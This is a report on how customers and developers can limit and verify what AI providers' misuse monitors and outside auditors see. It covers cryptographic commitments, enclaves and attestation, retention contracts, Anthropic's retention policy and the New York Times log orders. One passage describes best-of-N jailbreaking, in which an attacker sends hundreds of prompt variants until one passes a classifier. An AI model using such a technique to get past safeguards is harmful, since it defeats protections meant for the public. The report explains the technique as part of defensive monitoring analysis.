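# Limits on what outside monitors and auditors of AI systems may see: cryptographic and contractual assurance

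## Who inspects AI systems, and what a limit on inspection must cover

Companies that sell access to AI models scan their customers' traffic for misuse, and outside evaluators and regulators examine those companies' own models and records. Both customers and developers usually accept some inspection but object to more. A law firm may accept a scan for malware but refuse one that also records which clients it is advising. A developer may let outsiders test a model but refuse to show them how it trained the model.

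The two parties can agree on a limit to what the inspector may see through ordinary negotiation, but it is much harder for the inspected party to know afterwards that the inspector kept to it. For most of what the limit covers, the inspected party has only the inspector's promise. Cryptography and specialized hardware can replace part of that promise with proof. They are good at proving which program ran on which data, but poor at proving what the inspector wanted to know or what happened to the answer.

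### A bank and a developer

Providers have reason to watch traffic for misuse. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: hacking, fraud, covert influence campaigns, surveillance, the misuse of biology, work on conventional weapons, and distillation (training one model on the answers of another). In one group of intrusions, the attackers stole AI access keys from a target's software vendors and used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations, so traffic under a customer's name does not always come from that customer. A monitor (a party or program that continuously watches an AI system's traffic) therefore has reason to look for far more than any one customer would list.

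A hypothetical bank's staff and software send 10,000 requests a day to an AI provider. The requests contain client names, draft contracts, source code and occasionally details of unannounced mergers. The bank agrees that the provider may scan them only for cyber and biological misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar monitoring system, which the company designed with, among others, a body whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Its automated scans look for stolen credentials and attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities.

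An auditor is an outside party that examines a developer's model, data or practices against an agreed question. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for such audits, which it defines as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and holds that they need deep access to non-public information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that it wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators examine such information and has them share evidence and conclusions. For example, a developer might admit an evaluator to test one unreleased model for its skill at breaking into computers. The evaluator may test that model and report on it, but may not examine the developer's other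 models, its training methods or its customers' data.

The developer has a stronger bargaining position than the bank, which depends on a provider that runs both the model and the scan. The developer often writes the terms of its own inspection, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. When OpenAI announced four outside assessors in November 2026, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases the company approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff they speak to. A narrow scope can protect a trade secret, but it can also keep an assessor from reaching unfavorable findings. The bank has a more immediate stake in a narrow scope. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a survey of twenty ways to govern AI models in use,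 points out that monitoring individual queries directly affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not.

### Five questions of scope

The scope of an inspection is what the inspector may collect, ask, learn, keep and pass on. An agreement can set strict limits on one of these and none on another, so it helps to consider each separately.

| Question | The bank | The developer |
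|---|---|---|
| What does the inspector collect? | Every request and reply, or a sample; with or without account names | Answers from one model, or also its weights, training data and staff interviews |
| What does it ask of the material? | Whether a request shows cyber or biological misuse | Whether the model can break into computers |
| What does it release, and to whom? | An alert to the bank or to the provider, with or without the text | A public finding, with or without redactions |
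| What does it keep? | Nothing, or some weeks of traffic | Notes, transcripts, copies of documents |
| Does it inspect anything outside the agreed channel? | A further scan of the same traffic | Tests of other models, informal talks with staff |

Under zero data retention (ZDR) terms, for example, a provider does not keep prompts and responses once it has processed a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) calls this "a clear promise", but the promise covers only retention. The same announcement explains that the safety systems compatible with ZDR evaluate each interaction individually. These systems still scan the text, and the customer cannot tell from a commitment to delete it what the scan looked for.

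How much an evaluator may see is also separate from how much it may publish. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, have roughly the same access to Anthropic's systems as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's findings but cannot veto them. Evaluators on the company's lowest tier of access see less and need approval to publish. Broader access need not bring more freedom to publish, since an evaluator could in principle see everything and publish only a "yes" or "no".

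A limit on release must cover how much information leaves as well as where it goes. A monitor may send out only a safety signal, which is a short alert about suspected misuse without the underlying text. An output limit goes further and caps the information that may leave an inspection, counted in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The cap does little unless it applies to a fixed period. At one bit per request, the bank's traffic would yield 10,000 bits a day, enough for 1,250 characters of ordinary text at eight bits each. One bit per day is far tighter, but even that bit can do damage if it reveals whether the bank is about to bid for a rival.

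The idea of shaping an information flow in this way has a name. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, say that a system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces predetermined standards about who should know what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge. Their examples include the secret ballot and the bomb-sniffing dog, which can report that a bag is safe and reveal nothing else about it. They divide the task into five components:

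- Input privacy hides data from whoever processes it.
- Output privacy stops a recipient from working backwards from the result to the data.
- Input verification lets a recipient check where the data came from.
- Output verification lets a recipient check how someone processed the data.
- Flow governance settles who has authority to change the arrangement.

These correspond fairly well to collecting, asking, releasing and keeping. Inspection outside the agreed channel fits less well, because the components describe a flow that the parties have declared, and the concern here is about undeclared flows.

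### Promises, mathematics and sealed hardware

Contractual assurance is a promise about scope, backed by legal remedies and damage to reputation if the inspector breaks it and is found out. It can cover anything that words can describe, including what a person does with a piece of information next year. No technical method can cover as much. Its weakness is that a breach may go undetected. If the provider asked one extra question about the bank's traffic, the bank would get the same replies at the same price and would have no evidence to show a court.

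Cryptographic assurance means that a limit holds, or that a breach can be detected, because of mathematics and keys rather than anyone's good conduct. For example, a provider that stores an encrypted file but lacks the key cannot read it. Most such limits use the same few standard components.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256 standard. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even a comma gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash, so two parties can compare hashes to confirm that they hold the same program without sending the program.

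A digital signature uses two keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature on a message, but anyone can check it with the public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed that exact message, but not that the message is true.

A cryptographic commitment is a short value that a party publishes in advance to fix a file or model without revealing it. In a simple version, the party picks a long random number *r*, combines it with the file *m*, and publishes the hash *c* = H(*r*, *m*). When the party later discloses *r* and *m*, anyone can recompute *c* to check them. The party has no practical way to find a different file that gives the same *c*. The random number protects files short enough to guess. Without it, the bank could hash a few thousand plausible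 scan descriptions and see which one matched.

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose memory the machine's operator cannot normally read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) specifies that the isolation holds even against the operating system and the hypervisor, the software layer that runs virtual machines. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains that chips commonly achieve this by encrypting data before sending it from the processor to main memory, with keys that no software on the machine can reach. The operator can still observe the pattern of memory use but sees only encrypted contents.

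Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that identifies the exact software running in an enclave. As the software loads, the chip computes a hash of it, called the measurement, and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. A remote party compares the measurement with the one it expects. A match is evidence that genuine hardware launched the approved program.

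Sealed hardware of this kind combines cryptographic assurance with trust in the hardware and its maker. The hashes and signatures are mathematical, but anyone relying on them must also trust that the chip does not leak its secrets and that the manufacturer issues keys honestly. As Gloria Z notes, anyone able to certify a hardware key could in principle produce valid reports about software that never ran, even without the chip. Ansari found that fifteen of the twenty mechanisms in the survey, which covers more than enclaves, rely on technology already in commercial use. None rated adequate against a deployer (the party that runs a model for others) with the resources of a state. That risk may be reasonable for a bank dealing with an ordinary commercial provider, but probably not for two rival governments.

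### Why the limit on questions is a promise by default

Because of how current classifiers work, none of these mechanisms limits what an inspector can ask of the data unless someone designs it to.

Older safety classifiers learned what to flag from examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that people assemble thousands of texts labeled safe or unsafe under some policy, and the classifier infers the boundary without ever receiving the policy itself. Changing the policy means retraining the classifier, just as a sniffer dog must be retrained to find something else. The model that OpenAI released, gpt-oss-safeguard, takes a written policy along with the content to judge, so users can supply whatever policy they want. OpenAI suggests uses unrelated to danger, such as sorting out posts about cheating on a gaming forum. A related internal tool lets OpenAI change its safety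 policies in live products faster than it could retrain a classifier.

*Shieldstral* (2026), which presents a small classifier of three billion parameters, makes it clear how little has to change. Each input has three variable fields: an instruction that sets the strictness, a yes-or-no query, and the document under review. The model computes one number for "yes" and one for "no", and converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

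$$s = \frac{e^{z_{yes}}}{e^{z_{yes}} + e^{z_{no}}}$$

A score above 0.5 counts as a yes. During training, the developers paired the same text with matching and non-matching queries so that the model would learn to answer the query, not just react to unpleasant content. For example, a text about a kidnapping should get a "no" when the query is about physical violence.

If a model of this type scans the bank's traffic with the query "Does this text seek help in making a biological weapon?", it is the scanner that the bank agreed to. Changing the query to "Does this text reveal the writer's political affiliation?" turns it into a scanner of the staff's politics. A classifier trained mainly on safety questions might do the second job badly, but a more general one would do it adequately. The code, weights, computers and stream of requests all stay the same. Only the query changes, and the bank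 cannot see it because it is on the provider's side.

The bank also cannot work it out from what it sees. The replies come back unchanged. An alert about malware shows that somebody asked about malware, but not whether somebody also asked about politics. A month without alerts does not rule out any query.

Attestation alone cannot show the bank whether the agreed scanner or the political one is running. It measures the program at launch, and a query that arrives later as data does not change the measurement, so both scanners can produce the same hash under the same valid signature. The provider could build the query into the measured software, but the bank would then need to read that software. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes the general point that attestation ties a run to a specific piece of code but cannot by itself convince an outsider that hidden code has any particular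 property. Without further measures, only the contract restricts the scanner to cyber and biological misuse.

An evaluator's questions are somewhat easier to observe. If the evaluator reaches the model through the developer's own interface, the developer can log every prompt. But the log doesn't show why the evaluator asked a question, and prompts about network intrusion may also reveal something about the training data. A developer that reads the tests can also prepare its next model for them, so the evaluator has a legitimate reason to keep its questions private.

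### Copying, bundling and the overseer

Suppose the inspector did ask only the agreed question. Trask and colleagues identify three difficulties that remain, and all of them predate AI.

The copy problem is that whoever receives information also gains control over its use. Law may punish misuse afterwards, but no technical barrier prevents it. A reviewer at the provider who opens a merger memo to check an alert still knows what it said after deleting the file. Trask and colleagues concede that this problem "can never truly be solved". They propose to limit the harm through law, social sanctions and tools that process data without exposing it.

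The bundling problem is that proving one fact tends to reveal others. A driver's license proves that its holder is old enough to enter a bar, but it also shows everything else on the card. Cutting out the date of birth would hide the rest, but a doorman would have no reason to trust the scrap. Similarly, an inspector may have to collect a lot of data to answer a narrow question. At the bank, it may take the whole conversation to tell whether a request for intrusion code is an attack or a routine test of the bank's own defenses. Anthropic argues that the most sophisticated misuse is spread over many sessions and accounts, so a monitor that judges each exchange separately and then discards it will miss the pattern.

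Developers face the same difficulty. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what OpenAI's assessors may receive, depending on the evaluation: saved versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the responsible engineers. OpenAI says assessors need this evidence and context to find failures it had not anticipated. A person familiar with the negotiations between labs and evaluators told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, and that this leads to disputes and redactions.

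Cryptography can sometimes reveal one fact without the others bundled with it. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, point to methods that prove a person is above the drinking age without disclosing their date of birth, name or address. This works because age is a definite field that an authority can sign. "Cyber misuse", by contrast, is a judgment about an entire text, so something has to process all of it.

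A trusted third party could hold the data and answer the question for both sides. But somebody must then oversee that party, which knows more than the others, and this is the recursive oversight problem. METR, for example, has confidential access from several developers. Its post on protecting that information (METR, 2026) describes sorting it into six levels, from public to internally siloed, partly to limit who inside the organization knows what. METR's later account of security incidents (2026) reports that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March 2026 and ran up a substantial bill in credits. Further probing in May included a failed attempt to reach internal data through an access point that METR had left exposed by mistake. The consequences were limited, and METR treated both as near-misses. Still, a developer that shares secrets with an evaluator depends on the security of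 an organization it does not run.

Bluemke and colleagues add a problem for the inspector, the edit problem, in which whoever stores information can alter it before handing it over. The model that the evaluator tests may not be the one customers later use. Cryptography works well here because the developer can publish a commitment to the model before the test, and anyone with proper access can then check the deployed version against it.

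### Whether publishing the description would settle it

An obvious remedy is for the provider to publish the hidden description. The bank could then read the text, object to it, and hold the provider to it. Publication would also replace a loose assurance about "safety monitoring" with a specific statement that a court could find false.

Providers can answer that publication gives away trade secrets and helps attackers, who would rephrase their requests until the score fell below the threshold. This argument has some force for a detailed rulebook with worked examples, but little for a sentence stating that the scan covers cyber and biological misuse, which any attacker would assume anyway. Writing about automated decisions in general, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) warn in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that worries about gaming and trade secrecy can also mask self-serving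 behavior by the decision-maker. They propose a test for when a duty to disclose should apply despite such worries. As a compromise, the provider could show the full text to the bank in confidence and publish only a commitment to it.

A published description may not be the one in use. The provider could post one text and load another. It can also change a policy without retraining anything, so an accurate description may be out of date a day later. A transparency log, which is a public, append-only record built so that anyone can detect if an entry is later removed or altered, would help establish when each version was published. An attestation that covered both the description and the program could then tie a particular scan to a particular version of the description.

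A term such as "cyber misuse" is also ambiguous, because it may or may not include a bank's security team deliberately attacking its own systems. Even when the term is clearly defined, classifiers make mistakes. *Shieldstral* reports an F1 score of 91.3% on a test with 52 narrow categories of content, which is strong for such a small model but still leaves errors. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of true cases that the model catches. If the bank sent 10,000 innocent requests a day and a scanner wrongly flagged 1% of them, 100 would go to whoever reviews the flags, all under a description that the bank had approved.

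Publication offers the least protection against an undeclared scanner. A provider could publish its approved scanner's description, log each version, attest every run, and still pass a copy of the traffic to another program. Gloria Z describes a similar gap in hardware, where an auditor who verifies one isolated virtual machine learns only about that one. The same computer could start a second that bypasses all monitoring, and neither machine has any information about the other. To prevent undeclared scanning, the bank would have to control every place where its requests exist in readable form. Encryption could provide that control if only the approved scanner held the key. But the model must also process the requests to answer them, so in practice it would have to move inside the sealed hardware too, which is much more work than publishing a short policy.

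## Promises about retention: API contracts and the New York Times lawsuit

A bank that cannot check what a provider's scanner looks for can still negotiate how long the provider keeps its text. Retention matters because stored text can later be used for purposes outside the original agreement. The provider could run a new scan on it, a curious employee could read it, a thief could steal it, or a court could order the provider to hand it over. The usual protection is a contract, and the contracts of the two largest American providers changed several times in 2026.

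### What OpenAI keeps

The bank's software reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), the channel that programs use to send requests and receive replies. OpenAI's API documentation distinguishes two kinds of stored data, abuse monitoring logs and application state. Abuse monitoring logs help the company enforce its usage policies and may contain prompts, responses and metadata derived from them, such as classifier outputs. Application state is the data a feature must store to work, such as an uploaded file or a saved conversation.

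By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm". At 10,000 requests a day, the bank would have about 300,000 requests in the log at any time.

OpenAI offers two stricter settings, both of which require its approval. Modified Abuse Monitoring excludes customer content from the abuse logs, but features can still store what they need. Zero data retention also excludes that content and overrides the main storage switch, so a request to save a response has no effect. In return, the customer becomes responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies. Both settings exclude "customer content", which the documentation lists separately from the metadata derived from it. Under that wording, OpenAI could keep a record that one of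 the bank's requests scored high for malware even after the request itself is gone.

Some data is retained even under ZDR. ZDR does not cover stored conversations, uploaded files or fine-tuning jobs, which OpenAI keeps until the customer deletes them. If the bank's software calls an outside tool, the tool's operator applies its own retention policy. Prompt caching, which saves a model's intermediate calculations for reuse, may leave encrypted data on the processing machines for up to 24 hours. These exceptions are disclosed, but the bank has to know which features its developers use before it can say what ZDR covers.

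OpenAI's Safety Retention clause also lets it make particular models ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for specific customers, if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". OpenAI may then keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its staff may read it. Unflagged content stays under the old terms. A parallel clause, which sets no threshold of risk, lets OpenAI move a customer to encrypted logs on OpenAI's infrastructure, which people may not review unless the law requires it. In both cases OpenAI must give the customer written notice in advance, so the bank would have time to stop using the model but could not refuse the change.

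The remaining exception concerns child sexual abuse material. OpenAI scans images and files as customers submit them, and if the classifier detects a possible match, the company keeps the image for manual review regardless of the customer's settings. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, as OpenAI noted when it set out its ZDR plans in August 2026. If the match is false, a human reviewer still sees the customer's picture, although the terms otherwise promise that nobody at OpenAI will.

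### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic, by contrast, began requiring retention for two new models in June 2026. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners, and classed both as "Covered Models", its term for models whose capabilities create elevated risk if misused. The first version of Anthropic's *Covered Models*, published that day, set a minimum retention period of 30 days for prompts and responses. ZDR was not available for these models on any platform, including the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers with ZDR could keep it for older models.

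The company's reason was, again, misuse spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. Suppose each variation has a 1% chance of success, independent of the others. The chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is then

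$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95.$$

A classifier would block nearly all of the 300, but only a system that compares them would detect that they are parts of a single attack. Anthropic makes the same argument about espionage and data extortion campaigns, where each step may look like routine technical work.

Under the policy, no Anthropic employee can read retained conversations by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag. Every access is recorded in a log that reviewers cannot alter or suppress. Anthropic automatically deletes conversations after 30 days unless they have triggered a flag or the law requires the company to keep them. It can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*. Eligible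 customers can add their own encryption keys and receive records of access, which gives them more to check than a promise alone.

Many customers were not satisfied. Within a day, Reuters relayed a report in The Verge that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the change. According to Windows Central, Microsoft, which sells its own AI products, worried that a rival might gain access to flagged material during an investigation.

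By September the objections had spread. Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* says that Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, had pressed Anthropic for irrevocable ZDR guarantees before it would offer the models through its own products. The chipmaker Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks, and the consultancy Booz Allen barred employees from using the commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. The Information did not name its sources for these accounts, and none of the companies immediately answered Reuters' questions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* adds, from the same report, that a large US utility cancelled a planned test of Fable because Anthropic would not agree to an irrevocable ZDR policy.

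The important word in Palantir's reported demand is "irrevocable". A company that builds its products around a model may need years to replace it, so a privacy term the provider can withdraw protects the company much less than one fixed for the life of the contract. Anthropic also has a reason to refuse, because it cannot know today what a future model will be able to do or what kind of misuse it will need to look for.

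Security practitioners disagreed about whether 30 days was excessive. In comments collected by Global Security Mag, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security compared the complaints to early fears about cloud storage and called logging a fundamental part of security. He said anyone whose data is too sensitive to be logged can download a free model and run it on their own machines. Donald McFarlane of Xcape argued that a provider given a customer's data should have duties like those in a bailment, the legal relationship in which a garage holds a customer's car and may use it only for the agreed purpose. He also pointed out that thousands of mundane interactions can together reveal extraordinarily sensitive information. Anthropic makes the same argument about detecting attackers, since a month of traffic shows patterns that no single request does, whether the customer is an attacker or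 an honest bank.

Another of the practitioners, Steven Swift of Suzu Labs, expected customers to get used to the rule and ZDR to disappear along with the older models. So far that has not happened. In August OpenAI announced that it would preserve ZDR for its frontier models with a new monitoring system, Private Safety Processing. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) compares the two companies' policies. On September 2, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Anthropic had reversed its policy. After discussions with more than 100 enterprise customers, the company said that many of them, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with retention. It promised its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the monitoring data in the customer's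 cloud, and offered eligible customers ZDR in the meantime.

The concession is narrow. In the current version of Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which also lists the Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models of November 2026, the default retention period is still 30 days. The ZDR option covers the Fable models and a customer's internal business applications. It lasts for a limited time, and Anthropic "may modify or withdraw" it. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still scan all traffic. Customers won the concession because they could switch to another provider, so a bank that needs one particular model has less leverage.

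### What stands behind the promise

When a business customer sends personal data to a provider, the two normally sign a data processing agreement. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* (2024) is a typical example. It makes the customer the "controller", who decides why and how the data is processed, and OpenAI the "processor", who acts on the customer's instructions. OpenAI may process the data only to provide and support its services, but the addendum counts "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring" among those services. It does not say what such monitoring may look for, so the phrase covers a scan for cyber misuse but would also cover a much broader scan.

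The addendum also defines "Customer Data" as personal data. This covers the name of a client of the bank but not source code that identifies nobody. The provider's duties over that code depend on the confidentiality terms of the main contract.

OpenAI agrees to cooperate with a customer's audit where the law requires it, as European data protection law does for data processors. The customer must give reasonable notice, sign a confidentiality agreement, pay the whole cost and disrupt OpenAI's business as little as possible. Where the law permits, OpenAI may instead provide a summary of a third party's audit. Either way, the results are OpenAI's confidential information. Most customers will probably only get to read such a summary, since a provider with thousands of customers could hardly let them all conduct audits, and each visit would put other customers' data at risk.

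That third-party audit is often a SOC 2 audit, which follows a standard set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A company describes its system and lists its controls, such as "a manager approves every grant of access to customer data", and an independent accounting firm tests them. The audit always covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. OpenAI (2026) tells business customers that it has completed a SOC 2 audit covering security and confidentiality.

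A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Because nobody can inspect every event in that period, the auditor takes samples. To test access controls, the auditor might ask for a list of all 500 access grants made during the year, pick 25, and check that a manager approved each one. To test deletion, the auditor might inspect the setting that erases logs after 30 days and check a few data stores for anything older.

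Sampling of this kind is good at catching widespread carelessness but poor at catching rare events. If 50 of the 500 grants lacked approval, a random sample of 25 would have a more than 90% chance of including at least one of them. The chance falls to about 23% if five grants lacked approval, and to 5% if only one did.

These figures assume that the improper grant is on the list. Auditors test whether the lists they receive are complete, but they work from the company's own systems, so a manager who copied traffic to an unlisted machine would leave nothing on the lists for the auditor to sample. The report also covers only the system that the company described and only a period that has already ended. The auditor doesn't normally compare the bank's contract with the query that a classifier runs, so a company can have excellent controls over who may change a scanner's policy and still load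 a policy that the bank never agreed to.

If the bank did discover a breach, it could sue, but it would have to prove what it lost, because contract damages are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its word. If the provider kept a merger memo for a year and nobody used it, the provable loss may be close to nothing. Commercial contracts also commonly cap liability, often at about a year's fees. A large customer can negotiate a fixed sum for each breach so that it doesn't have to prove its loss, but it would still have to discover the breach.

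Consumer-protection law fills part of the gap. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers without showing that any particular customer lost money. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage company, over allegations that the company had kept photos it had promised to delete when users deactivated their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Losing a model may deter an AI company more than a year's fees would. However, the commission also has to learn of a breach before it can act.

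### Why a secret breach stays secret

If the provider kept the bank's text for too long, the bank would have as little evidence of it as if the provider had asked an extra question of the text. If the bank suspected that the provider was holding its prompts for 300 days instead of 30, the addendum would let it ask for written confirmation of deletion where the law requires it, but that would be another statement from the provider. The provider has no practical way to show that no copies remain, even though it can show that it has erased one.

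The addendum's notice clause doesn't help much either. It requires OpenAI to tell the customer about a breach of its *security* once it becomes aware of one. That suits a hacker's intrusion, in which provider and customer are both victims. If the provider's own staff deliberately ran an extra scan, that might not count as a breach of security, and the people responsible for sending the notice might also be the ones who ordered the scan.

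A customer can set traps. For example, the bank could put a fictitious merger with an invented company name, or a web link that nobody else has, into its prompts and watch for signs that somebody acted on them. This would catch a careless thief who opened the link, but not a provider that stored the text and never used it, or used it only to compute statistics.

Customers cannot easily see even the data collection that their contracts permit. According to Tom's Hardware, the telecoms company C Spire has contracts that forbid OpenAI and Anthropic to train on its data but allow them to collect technical usage data. C Spire believes this includes which applications the models connect to, and worries that it may also include what the models do between replies. It says that neither provider has explained this clearly. Reuters mentions claims that OpenAI had trained on user data to help solve a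 mathematics problem, although OpenAI says it doesn't train on business customers' data unless they opt in. Customers cannot test such a statement from outside, and a provider cannot easily prove it even when it is true.

A provider weighing a breach would compare the gain with the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. If the penalty is $1 million and the chance is 2%, the expected cost is $20,000, which is very little for a large company. This calculation leaves out reputation, however, and the reaction to Anthropic's openly announced change suggests that a provider would lose a great deal of business if a secret change came out. Retaining data across a large system also takes engineers, any of whom may later resign and talk. These are good reasons to think that wholesale, deliberate violation is unlikely, but they apply less to one team running one extra query.

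### The New York Times orders

A lawsuit can force a provider to disclose what it has stored, and also to store more. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for copying its articles to build AI models. Other publishers and authors brought similar cases, and a federal court in New York now handles them all together. Before trial, each side must preserve relevant evidence and hand over what the other is entitled to see. The publishers wanted the logs of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, to find out how often it reproduced their work.

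In January 2025 they told the court that OpenAI might be deleting such logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who manages the exchange of evidence, at first refused to order OpenAI to preserve them all. According to Law360's *OpenAI*, she asked whether the company could instead set aside the chats that users wanted to delete, or remove identifying details from them. In her order of May 13, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), she noted that the company still had not said whether it would preserve those chats without a court order, and that the volume of deleted conversations appeared significant. She therefore directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted".

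The next day, OpenAI (2025) sent a letter asking Wang to reconsider, objecting that the order required it to disregard legal, contractual and ethical commitments to hundreds of millions of people, businesses and institutions. Wang did not withdraw the order. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported that at a hearing on May 27 she stressed that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever". District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on June 26. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he considered it permissible to infer that some users delete chats because they have used the model to infringe copyright.

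Keeping customers' deleted prompts that summer probably did not breach OpenAI's contracts with them, which weakens the contractual objection. OpenAI's published policies already made an exception for data that it was "legally required to retain", and so did the data processing addendum.

The order did not affect everyone. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) sets out who was covered:

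| Service | OpenAI's usual practice | Effect of the order |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | Removes deleted chats within 30 days | OpenAI had to keep them |
| API without ZDR | Removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days | OpenAI had to keep them |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Removes deleted chats within 30 days | Exempt |
| API with ZDR | Never logs inputs and outputs | Exempt |

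The two exemptions have different causes. OpenAI did store Enterprise customers' conversations, but Wang clarified at the May hearing that her order excluded them. She could have decided otherwise, then or later. ZDR customers were exempt because, by OpenAI's account, it had nothing of theirs to preserve.

The duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, more than four months after it began. In an update that October, OpenAI said it was still holding a limited set of user data from April to September 2025, which the Times wanted it to keep. Only a small, audited legal and security team could access that data, and OpenAI said it was not giving it to anyone "at this time". A chat that a user deleted in June 2025, expecting it to be gone by July, could therefore still have existed that autumn.

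### Twenty million conversations

The second dispute was about handing over logs. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the Times first asked for 1.4 billion conversations. The law firm Jones Walker's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) begins its account with a request for 120 million. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, which it called "surely more than enough", and the publishers accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample by keyword and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang rejected this in November, and Stein affirmed her ruling on January 5, 2026.

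OpenAI's argument concerned scope, as in this report's bank example. It said the publishers' question was about their own articles, so they should see only the conversations needed to answer it. The court took a broader view of the question because OpenAI's defense rests on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without consent, and one factor in fair use is the effect on the market for the original. Conversations that reproduce no article may still show whether people use ChatGPT as a substitute for one. Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but found three protections sufficient: the logs had been reduced from tens of billions to 20 million, identifying details were removed, and a protective order restricted what the lawyers could do with the material. He also distinguished the chats from wiretapped telephone calls, because users had submitted their words to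 OpenAI voluntarily.

OpenAI complied. It describes access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing material that is not directly relevant. These controls again limit what a person may do after reading something, and a court can punish violations. Even with names removed, a detailed account of a divorce or a lawsuit may identify the writer.

The 20 million conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024, and the sample leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and Enterprise logs, according to Anderson Kill, another law firm. It therefore doesn't include the deleted chats that OpenAI had to preserve in 2025. A user who deleted a conversation in 2023 kept it out of the publishers' hands. OpenAI had made the same promise to users who deleted conversations in June 2025, but by then the court had intervened, and those conversations were not erased on time.

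In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it installed a filter to block reproduction of protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She put off deciding on the penalties the plaintiffs had requested. In July the publishers pressed for sanctions, accusing the company of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their content, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported. OpenAI denied violating the preservation order or misrepresenting its search abilities. The sanctions could bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026).

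OpenAI now wants to rely on the sampled conversations. In a brief of October 23, 2026, it says its expert found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction in the whole sample, or about one in 830,000 conversations (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). Both sides have asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The publishers were still waiting for that ruling on November 2 (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). The case was still running on November 20, when *Dems Say DOJ Flouted Procedure With OpenAI MDL Letter* (Weld, 2026) reported that Democratic lawmakers had complained about the Justice Department's intervention in it.

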